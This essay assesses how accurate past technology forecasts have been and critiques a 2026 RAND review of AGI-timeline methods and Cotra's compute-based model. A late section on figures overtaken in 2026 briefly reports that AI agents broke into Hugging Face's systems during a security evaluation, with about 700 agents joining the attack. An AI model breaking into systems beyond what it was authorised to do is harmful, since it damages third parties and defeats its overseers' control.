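Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best, short-range forecasts beat longer ones, and six of the eight methods were significantly better than random guessing. But Mullins could not build a model that predicted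 which forecasts would be accurate, which means that much of the variation came from luck or something the team had not recorded.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a third study to learn how far it could trust long-range forecasts when making grants. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. She checked 435 of the 761 that were specific enough to assess, and 35 per cent succeeded under the same 30 per cent rule. This time, how far ahead the forecasts looked made almost no difference, with success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that.

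| Method | Forecasts verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table omits two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method did better. Her test doesn't support that conclusion for expert opinion. She checked only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and took a lack of evidence that it was worse as proof that it was better. The other four methods in the table did beat 21 per cent by more than chance would easily explain.

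The ranking of methods is also uncertain, because the forecasts for each method came from only a few documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the quantitative trend forecasts and half of the successful ones. Without it, quantitative trend forecasts succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, roughly the same as forecasts from models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 Delphi study, so the 16 per cent success rate for experts mostly reflects that study.

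About a third of the events in those expert forecasts had happened at all by the time of the study, compared with about two-thirds of those in forecasts based on quantitative trends. In the 2013 article, experts did better on this measure. This difference weakens the often-repeated idea that expert judgment is better for predicting whether something will happen and data is better for predicting when.

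### A higher score for military forecasts

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. They reduced the predictions to 81 statements, such as one that an unmanned ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for predictions that were partly right. A technology counted as available if anyone in the developed world had qualified a working system through testing, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

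The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour 0.65.

These are impressive figures for forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead, but nobody estimated how well an informed guess would have done. A forecaster who lists only technologies already well into development will get most of them right. The study also ignored technologies that arrived without being predicted, though Kott and Perconti consider such omissions just as serious a failure. They released their results in 2018, two years before the target date, which may have lowered the score a little because some predictions could still have come true by then.

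### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they treated timing differently. If somebody predicted in 1995 that robotic scouts would be available in 2020, the forecast would succeed under the 30 per cent rule if they arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If they arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under that rule because the predicted date was too late, but the Army scientists would give it full marks because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. A set of forecasts can therefore score 0.76 for availability and much lower for dates.

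The 30 per cent rule also becomes more lenient as forecasts get longer. For her random guess, Mullins assumed that an event could happen at any point in a 59-year period. A guess would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time for a ten-year forecast, which has a seven-year window, and about 32 per cent of the time for a thirty-year forecast, which has a 19-year window. The success rate in her sample hardly changed with forecast length, so the longest forecasts beat guessing by much less than the ten-year ones did.

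That does not explain why the 2013 article, which used the same rule, found so few long-range successes. The choice of forecasts is a more likely reason. The 2013 team covered only technology and, according to Kott and Perconti, removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. Open Philanthropy picked the documents for the 2018 study partly for their analytical rigour. The 2018 study's wider range of subjects does not account for its better result, because the technology forecasts in those documents succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

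Results were closer when two studies scored the same book, in which Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these "good and timely". Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 as successes.

The studies agree that information technology is easier to forecast than most other technologies. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of AI hardware, but there is no comparable trend for AGI.

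### The forecasts that nobody can score

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from this work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he argued that old forecasts teach us little because they were often too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would progress by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". One judge might count a chess program as a high-IQ machine, while another might decide that nothing built by 2000 qualified.

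Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if she was 50 per cent sure of each, but not if she was 90 per cent sure. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since nobody had a definite plan to check the results.

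In the 2018 study, Mullins rejected only eight of 769 forecasts as too vague, but her team had already passed over statements that did not look like forecasts with a date, and 41 per cent of the forecasts they verified needed moderate or heavy interpretation. The small number of rejections is therefore weak evidence against the complaint about vagueness. Her team did not verify 43 per cent of the usable forecasts, for lack of time or good enough information. Muehlhauser also found the random-guess baselines in these studies unconvincing. His doubts seem justified, because the chance of a lucky guess varies so much with the length of the forecast.

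A few forecasters have made their own predictions easier to check. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) began an annual review of predictions he had published a year earlier about AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight. The predictions have dates running to 2050, and he plans to keep scoring them for as long as he lives.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 published AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a date range and the median for a group of experts. They kept the dates unchanged for predictions of a weaker or stronger kind of AI, because the collection had roughly as many of one as of the other. They used context to judge which year phrases such as "within thirty years"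 meant.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI, and that both sets of dates resembled those in predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. If people say "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010, at most one of those groups can be about right. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no support for it.

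The finding about experts rested on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used described how each prediction was reached, and its "expert authority" label covered both experts relying on intuition and non-experts citing experts. An expert who had built a model would have been put in the other group. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. The correction leaves open whether experts' dates differ from other people's, but does not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

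That cluster has other possible explanations. Someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to publish a prediction than someone who expects it in 200, so a collection of public statements will contain too many early dates. The comparison with failed predictions has a similar problem. The failed group includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, which excludes, for example, a 1990 prediction of AI by 2050. Surveys avoid some of this selection because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date.

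### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much better-controlled tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and specialists made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The 172 questions ranged from AI benchmarks due within a few years to human extinction by 2100.

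Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups were about as far apart after four months as when they started. The median AI expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

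This is puzzling if both groups were weighing the same evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues think people are more inclined to look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were. The sceptics could have had the same bias, since someone who dismisses a risk in 2100 is also unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Alternatively, the groups may have started with very different views of how often the world changes radically, a disagreement that four months of argument about AI was unlikely to settle.

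The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

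### What four AI questions can reveal

Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on four AI questions, and the resulting Brier score if each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no event. A perfect Brier score is zero, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth outcome was a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

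| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Their Brier score | Specialists' probability | Their Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

For the first outcome, the superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.093)², or 0.82. The specialists did better on all four questions, but both groups did much worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time.

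How damaging this is depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But better language models helped with all four. If the outcomes always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the specialists. The results would then favour the specialists by less than 4 to 1.

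Because all four questions turned out the same way, they also can't show whether a forecaster was knowledgeable or just enthusiastic. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to every prediction of fast progress would score an almost perfect 0.01 on these questions. On four similar questions about a field where progress was slow, she would score 0.81 each, bringing her overall average to 0.41. That is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50 per cent every time.

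In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields, and AI happened to progress quickly.

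By 2026, the median expert on the institute's newer standing panel had also underestimated progress on at least one coding benchmark. This is a useful second sample, but the same institute ran both exercises, and both cover a period of unusually rapid progress.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to decades

The case for trusting good short-range forecasters about the distant future is that some of their habits should help at any range. They look up how often similar things have happened, avoid extreme probabilities without strong evidence, and change their minds when they should. Some long-range forecasts have also done well. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used past data to test economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead. For GDP growth, productivity growth and inflation, several models' 68 per cent intervals contained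 the real value about 68 per cent of the time in the median country.

That is good calibration over half a century, but it comes from statistical models applied to quantities with long records. Human judgment has been tested less often at that range. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. In another case that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur over the next 30 years, and got 13 right. Tossing a coin for each development would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

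The argument against inferring long-range skill from short-range accuracy is that the two kinds of forecast require different approaches. Over a year or two, it is often best to assume that little will change, as the simple rules in the tournament showed. A forecaster who always assumes this will build up an excellent record and then miss the arrival of transformative AI, which is a large change by definition. According to Muehlhauser, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within six months. Long-range forecasters also get no feedback until it is too late to learn from it.

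The tournament provides some evidence on this, but less than its organisers had hoped. Forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold noticeably different views on long-run risks from those who were less accurate, so short-range records can't be used to decide which side to believe about extinction. These records might still predict accuracy over decades, because good forecasters can disagree and some of them will be right. This can only be tested with long-range questions that have resolved. The next set comes due in 2030 and includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and specialists put it at 9 per cent.

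### Missing a benchmark date and missing AGI

The size of the error in a benchmark forecast isn't enough to correct an AGI timeline, because the correction depends on why the forecast was wrong. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2032 and to reach AGI in 2060, and the gold came seven years early. That result is consistent with three explanations that call for different corrections. If she thinks all of AI is running seven years ahead of her expectations, she should move AGI to 2053. If she thinks progress is twice as fast as she assumed, she should move it much closer. If she thinks Olympiad problems need less general ability than she had assumed, 2060 could still be her best estimate.

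In both Fye and colleagues' sample and the 2018 study, forecasters were about as likely to expect events too early as too late, so the older record doesn't offer a simple correction either. AI forecasters have made both mistakes. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, while the tournament's participants in 2022 expected AI to succeed at school mathematics later than it did.

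## RAND's 2026 review of forecasting methods

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes, so for now people have to judge it by its methods. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues try to assess the methods used across the whole field. They compare surveys, prediction platforms, compute-centred models and trend extrapolation, explain why experts disagree, and advise governments on how to plan, but they don't predict a date for AGI themselves.

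Sarma and colleagues wrote the review mainly for American officials, and they assume that investment and progress will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They think economists' work on technological change would become more relevant than the AGI literature if AI stagnated. They mention Farmer and Lafond's study of cost trends only when discussing that scenario, although the study's formula for forecast errors was designed for technologies that keep improving.

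### How RAND produced the review

Language models wrote most of the text. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, which drafted the chapters from what they had learned in training. The human authors checked the drafts, added recent publications and asked for revisions, often many times. They found invented papers, wrong dates, misattributed quotations and conflated concepts. At the end, each author separately checked every reference.

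At least one error remains in the review. Its summary correctly defines HLMI in Grace's surveys, but its methods chapter gives Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition for the same results. Nobody outside the team can tell whether a model or a person made the mistake.

Sarma and colleagues relied on their own expertise to choose literature, starting with the frameworks that dominate the debate and moving outwards to related work. This approach, together with drafting from a model's memory, probably favours work that people discuss a lot online. The reference lists include three articles from *Futures*, one from the *International Journal of Forecasting* and none from *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They omit the 2021 research agenda, the studies by Fye and Mullins that checked old technology forecasts, and Rowe and Wright's work on Delphi. RAND created the Delphi method, yet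 the review gives it one paragraph in an appendix and does not rate it. Sarma and colleagues are right that AGI forecasts have no track record, but they left out the nearest substitute, the record of long-range forecasts about other technologies.

Philanthropic gifts partly funded the review. Cotra and Kokotajlo, who have both built timeline models, commented on it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of short timelines, also commented. He argues that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

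The review has two other, less obvious conflicts of interest. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but three of those organisations made the models that drafted the review. The authors also list RAND among the groups whose testing of AI systems deserves more public money. Neither fact shows that the conclusions are biased. The authors noticed no pattern of errors in one direction, though they don't describe any test for one.

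### Verdicts on the main methods

Sarma and colleagues value surveys for showing how much researchers disagree and how their views change after major events. Their main reservation is that knowing about AI doesn't mean knowing how to forecast it. They also worry about the old tendency to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years whenever the question comes up, and note that the forecast of 2047 in Grace's team's 2023 survey was 24 years away.

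The forecast for HLMI in the surveys fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in December 2024, so the surveys as a series don't fit the pattern of people always saying "about twenty years".

Question wording shifts forecasts by slightly more than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues estimate in the review for a single definition. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, answers from respondents who had to name years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while answers from those who had to name probabilities put it 34 years away.

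Prediction platforms react to news faster than surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on short-range questions. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues doubt that a good short-range record carries over to AGI, partly because of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues described in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. The two publications agree on this point, but not independently, since one relies on the other. Alon's review of Delphi studies offers no comparison for the other methods.

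The review praises compute-centred models for making their assumptions explicit, but says nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested them. It considers trend extrapolation better grounded because it starts from observable data. The weakness of that method is that developers may train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. In one experiment, researchers removed an answer option from multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark, and GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing option 57 per cent of the time. That suggests it may have seen the questions in training, in which case its score would exaggerate its ability.

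The appendix also considers language models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's straight-line projection is that they will match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That would make forecasts much cheaper, but nobody would be able to check the long-range ones any sooner.

### What the ratings mean

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence, which they call signals:

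| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary for advanced AI but may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Timelines moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
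| Economic forecasts | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

According to a note under the table, the ratings measure the consistency and independence of each signal, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". A "high" rating for compute trends therefore means that the growth in compute is well established, not that AGI will follow from it. A "high" rating for timelines moving earlier doesn't make the earlier dates more likely to be right than the old ones.

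The ratings are questionable even on those terms. The review calls investment circular, because the companies spending the most also make some of the boldest predictions. They may also be spending for fear of falling behind a rival. So investment can be a consistent signal, but it is hardly an independent one. The two sources behind the rating for compute trends share a lead author, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. The rating may well be deserved, since other people can check much of that data, but the table doesn't cite a second team that has checked it.

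### Whether the methods agree independently

The review's central claim is that several independent methods point to AGI arriving earlier than people used to expect. It also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Such errors would make the agreement between methods weaker evidence for earlier AGI than it seems.

A standard formula shows how much less. If *n* forecasts have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, then averaging them is only as good as averaging

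*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Three methods with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 3/2.4, or 1.25 independent methods. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred methods are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured *ρ* for AGI forecasts, and without resolved forecasts nobody can.

There are good reasons to think the methods' forecasts are highly correlated. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and compute modellers all saw ChatGPT appear, and they read many of the same publications. The circle of forecasters is also small. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, mentions that Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform. The review uses the *AI 2027* scenario as its most detailed example of the case for short timelines, and relies partly on Lifland's work to estimate when AI might complete week-long projects.

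As further support, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is that assessment, which RAND also published. A redistributed copy lists RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, as the copyright holders. The two papers have different authors, but according to the review both groups examined "the same evidence", so their agreement adds little.

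The shift is also less uniform than the review implies. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. For full automation of labour, the date for a 50 per cent chance was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the date for a 10 per cent chance was later. Researchers clearly came to expect faster AI progress, but the large changes were mostly in answers to the broadest questions, where a small change in belief can shift the date by decades.

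Sarma and colleagues add that the range of estimates has narrowed, but they don't give a measure of this, and elsewhere they describe a range from months to decades. Grace's survey doesn't support the claim either. The band around its combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects the larger sample and does not mean respondents' predictions had converged.

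### Three disagreements behind the dates

The review traces most differences between forecasts to three disputes, which it calls cruxes. The most important is whether developers can reach AGI by giving present methods more compute and data. The case for this rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error *L* falls as training compute *C* rises:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

If *b* is 0.05, doubling compute cuts the error by about 3 per cent, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 29 per cent. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. But the formula predicts only error, usually in guessing the next piece of text, and does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that language models do not understand how the world works and that more compute will not change this. High-quality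 public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032, although synthetic data might replace it.

Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so the useful test is whether they can handle problems unlike those in their training data.

A second dispute is about how fast AI will spread through the economy, and the evidence is mixed. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Danish data showed minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024.

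Such findings don't settle much, because both sides can explain them. People who expect slow adoption see them as confirmation, while others reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity and that much more capable AI could itself help firms adopt it. The review acknowledges that this dispute may last until such systems exist. The METR trial does show forecasters that people's own reports of how much AI helps them are unreliable.

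The remaining dispute, over "takeoff", is about how quickly AI would improve once it could do much of AI research itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than any on record. Others expect years' worth of progress within months, perhaps hidden inside a company. Still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would hold progress back for a decade or more.

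Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may know more about what their systems can do, or they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

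These disputes are more useful than a list of dates because they show what evidence should change someone's mind. They can also be independent, as when someone expects AGI to arrive soon but be adopted slowly.

### Forecasts that influence what they predict

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Forecasting an early date may speed up development by attracting money and talent, or slow it down by leading governments to impose rules.

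The review's main example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then based its plans on it, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do so. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers benefited because suppliers and manufacturers could prepare for the same schedule.

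Reflexivity can make it impossible to publish the date that would have been correct if nobody had published anything. Suppose that companies expect AGI in 2045 but would in fact build it in 2040. Suppose also that for every year by which a respected forecast brings their expectations forward, extra investment brings the arrival forward by six months. If *p* is the published date, then

arrival = 2040 − 0.5 × (2045 − *p*).

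Publishing a forecast of 2040 causes AGI to arrive in mid-2037, and only a forecast of 2035 comes true. If early forecasts instead led to regulation that delayed AGI by the same amount, the only forecast to come true would fall between 2041 and 2042.

The review doesn't estimate how strongly forecasts influence AI progress, or whether they speed it up or slow it down overall. Moore's law may be a poor guide because it gave chip makers a measurable target every year, which a predicted date for AGI doesn't do for AI companies. This influence would also make forecasters harder to score. Someone who correctly predicted an early date might have understood the technology well, or might have helped persuade investors to fund it.

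### Using forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to stop arguing about exact probabilities and treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners do the same when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review recommends building capabilities that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems.

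The review's advice to treat forecasts as scenarios is sound when preparation is cheap. If a testing centre costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million if AGI arrives early, it is worth building when the probability of early arrival is above 2 per cent. Forecasters who put that probability at 10 per cent and 60 per cent can agree to build it. But if the centre costs $200 million, the threshold is 40 per cent, and only the second forecaster would support building it. The review acknowledges that some policies make sense only on certain timelines. Officials still need probabilities to decide on those policies, and treating forecasts as scenarios won't provide them.

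The review also describes the objection that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. Badly designed rules could burden small companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. In response, the review recommends timing each policy according to the evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, while help for workers can largely wait for visible effects on jobs if governments have built the necessary systems in advance.

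The review's most useful proposal is for outsiders to test influential models. Other teams would rebuild Cotra's model, vary its inputs, look for cases where it fails, and develop alternatives with different assumptions. Forecasters would also compete to predict AI milestones six to 24 months away, to find out whose judgment deserves more weight.

A small precedent suggests that such contests can be informative. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. However, progress was fast throughout, so the experiment has the same limitation as the AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion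 Tournament.

### Figures that 2026 has overtaken

The review describes AI as of February 2026, and parts of it were out of date within months. It gives METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 as nearly five hours, but by May METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The large survey it calls the most recent put HLMI at 2047, but AI Impacts has since published a date of 2042. The review puts annual spending on AI infrastructure by four large technology companies at over $300 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reports planned capital spending of more than twice that, although the two totals may not cover the same things.

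Mathematics has changed the most since the review was written. The review says that leading models were "well below expert level" on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and recommends its design as likely to last. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated. The review also says models were "well below expert" on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although an earlier chapter gives a top score of about 85 per cent.

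The review also describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

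Yet the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI has barely changed, moving from about 2033 in early 2026 to October 2032 in July (Metaculus, July 2026). Its forecasters may have expected progress this fast, or they may think these tests reveal little about general ability.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That appears to be about halfway to that threshold in six months, but leading work under human supervision may not be what the review means by substantial automation, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Before using the threshold, officials would need a definition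 of substantial automation that outsiders could check.

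## Comparison with syntheses built on computing-power models

According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra's 2020 report is the most influential compute-centred model. Later modellers have extended it. Reviewers from the effective-altruist research community have combined it with other forecasts to produce a single date, which academic reviewers have seldom tried to do.

### How much compute Cotra thought AI would need

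Cotra forecasts transformative AI, which she defines as AI that would raise world economic growth about tenfold, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent.

To estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses six reference points from biology:

- The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does over a lifetime.
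- The evolution anchor is the total computation that evolution took to produce the human brain.
- The genome anchor assumes that the AI has about as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural-network anchors assume that the AI runs on roughly as much compute as a brain and is built like present-day networks. They differ in how long it takes to get useful feedback during training.

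She gives the neural-network anchors the most weight. For those,

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*.

*F* is the compute the AI uses in one "subjective second", the time it takes to do about as much thinking as a human does in a second. Cotra's central figure is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and *KP*^*α* is the number of training examples a model of that size needs.

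*H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the AI must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model predicting the next word in a customer-service call gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company may wait months. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could probably automate more than 5 per cent of paid work, or make it far more efficient. But transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, and training those could require a very long horizon.

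Cotra's median requirement for the neural-network anchors ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. The formula makes the requirement proportional to the horizon length, *H*, so increasing *H* from one second to 116 days covers this range. Across all six anchors, the estimates range from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90 per cent of her probability among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

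### From a requirement to a year

The compute a developer can afford grows because hardware gets cheaper, algorithms get better and budgets get bigger. Modellers often count better algorithms as if they were extra hardware and call the total "effective compute". They measure its growth in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, which can simply be added together. Suppose that each year hardware prices contribute 0.15 orders of magnitude, algorithms 0.2 and budgets 0.25. Effective compute then grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold. If *A*₀ is what a developer can afford at the start, *R* is the requirement and *g* is the yearly growth,

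arrival year = starting year + (log₁₀ *R* − log₁₀ *A*₀) / *g*.

A requirement ten times larger delays arrival by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 years. That is a short delay, but estimates of *R* differ by far more than a factor of ten. The table assumes that a developer could afford 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2020.

| Compute required | Arrival if growth stays at 0.6 | Arrival if budgets never grow (0.35) |
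|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2032 | 2040 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2043 | 2060 |
| 10^52 FLOP | 2067 | 2100 |

The choice of requirement moves the date by 35 years in one column and 60 in the other, and better data on chip prices would do little to narrow these ranges. The assumed growth in spending matters too, because budgets cannot keep rising at that rate. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and raised its spending by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year would reach $1 trillion in twelve years.

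*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Cotra's best guess with the conservative and aggressive forecasts she published alongside it. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2 per cent in the conservative forecast, 18 per cent in the best guess and 45 per cent in the aggressive forecast. The conservative median is 2090, about forty years after the best-guess median.

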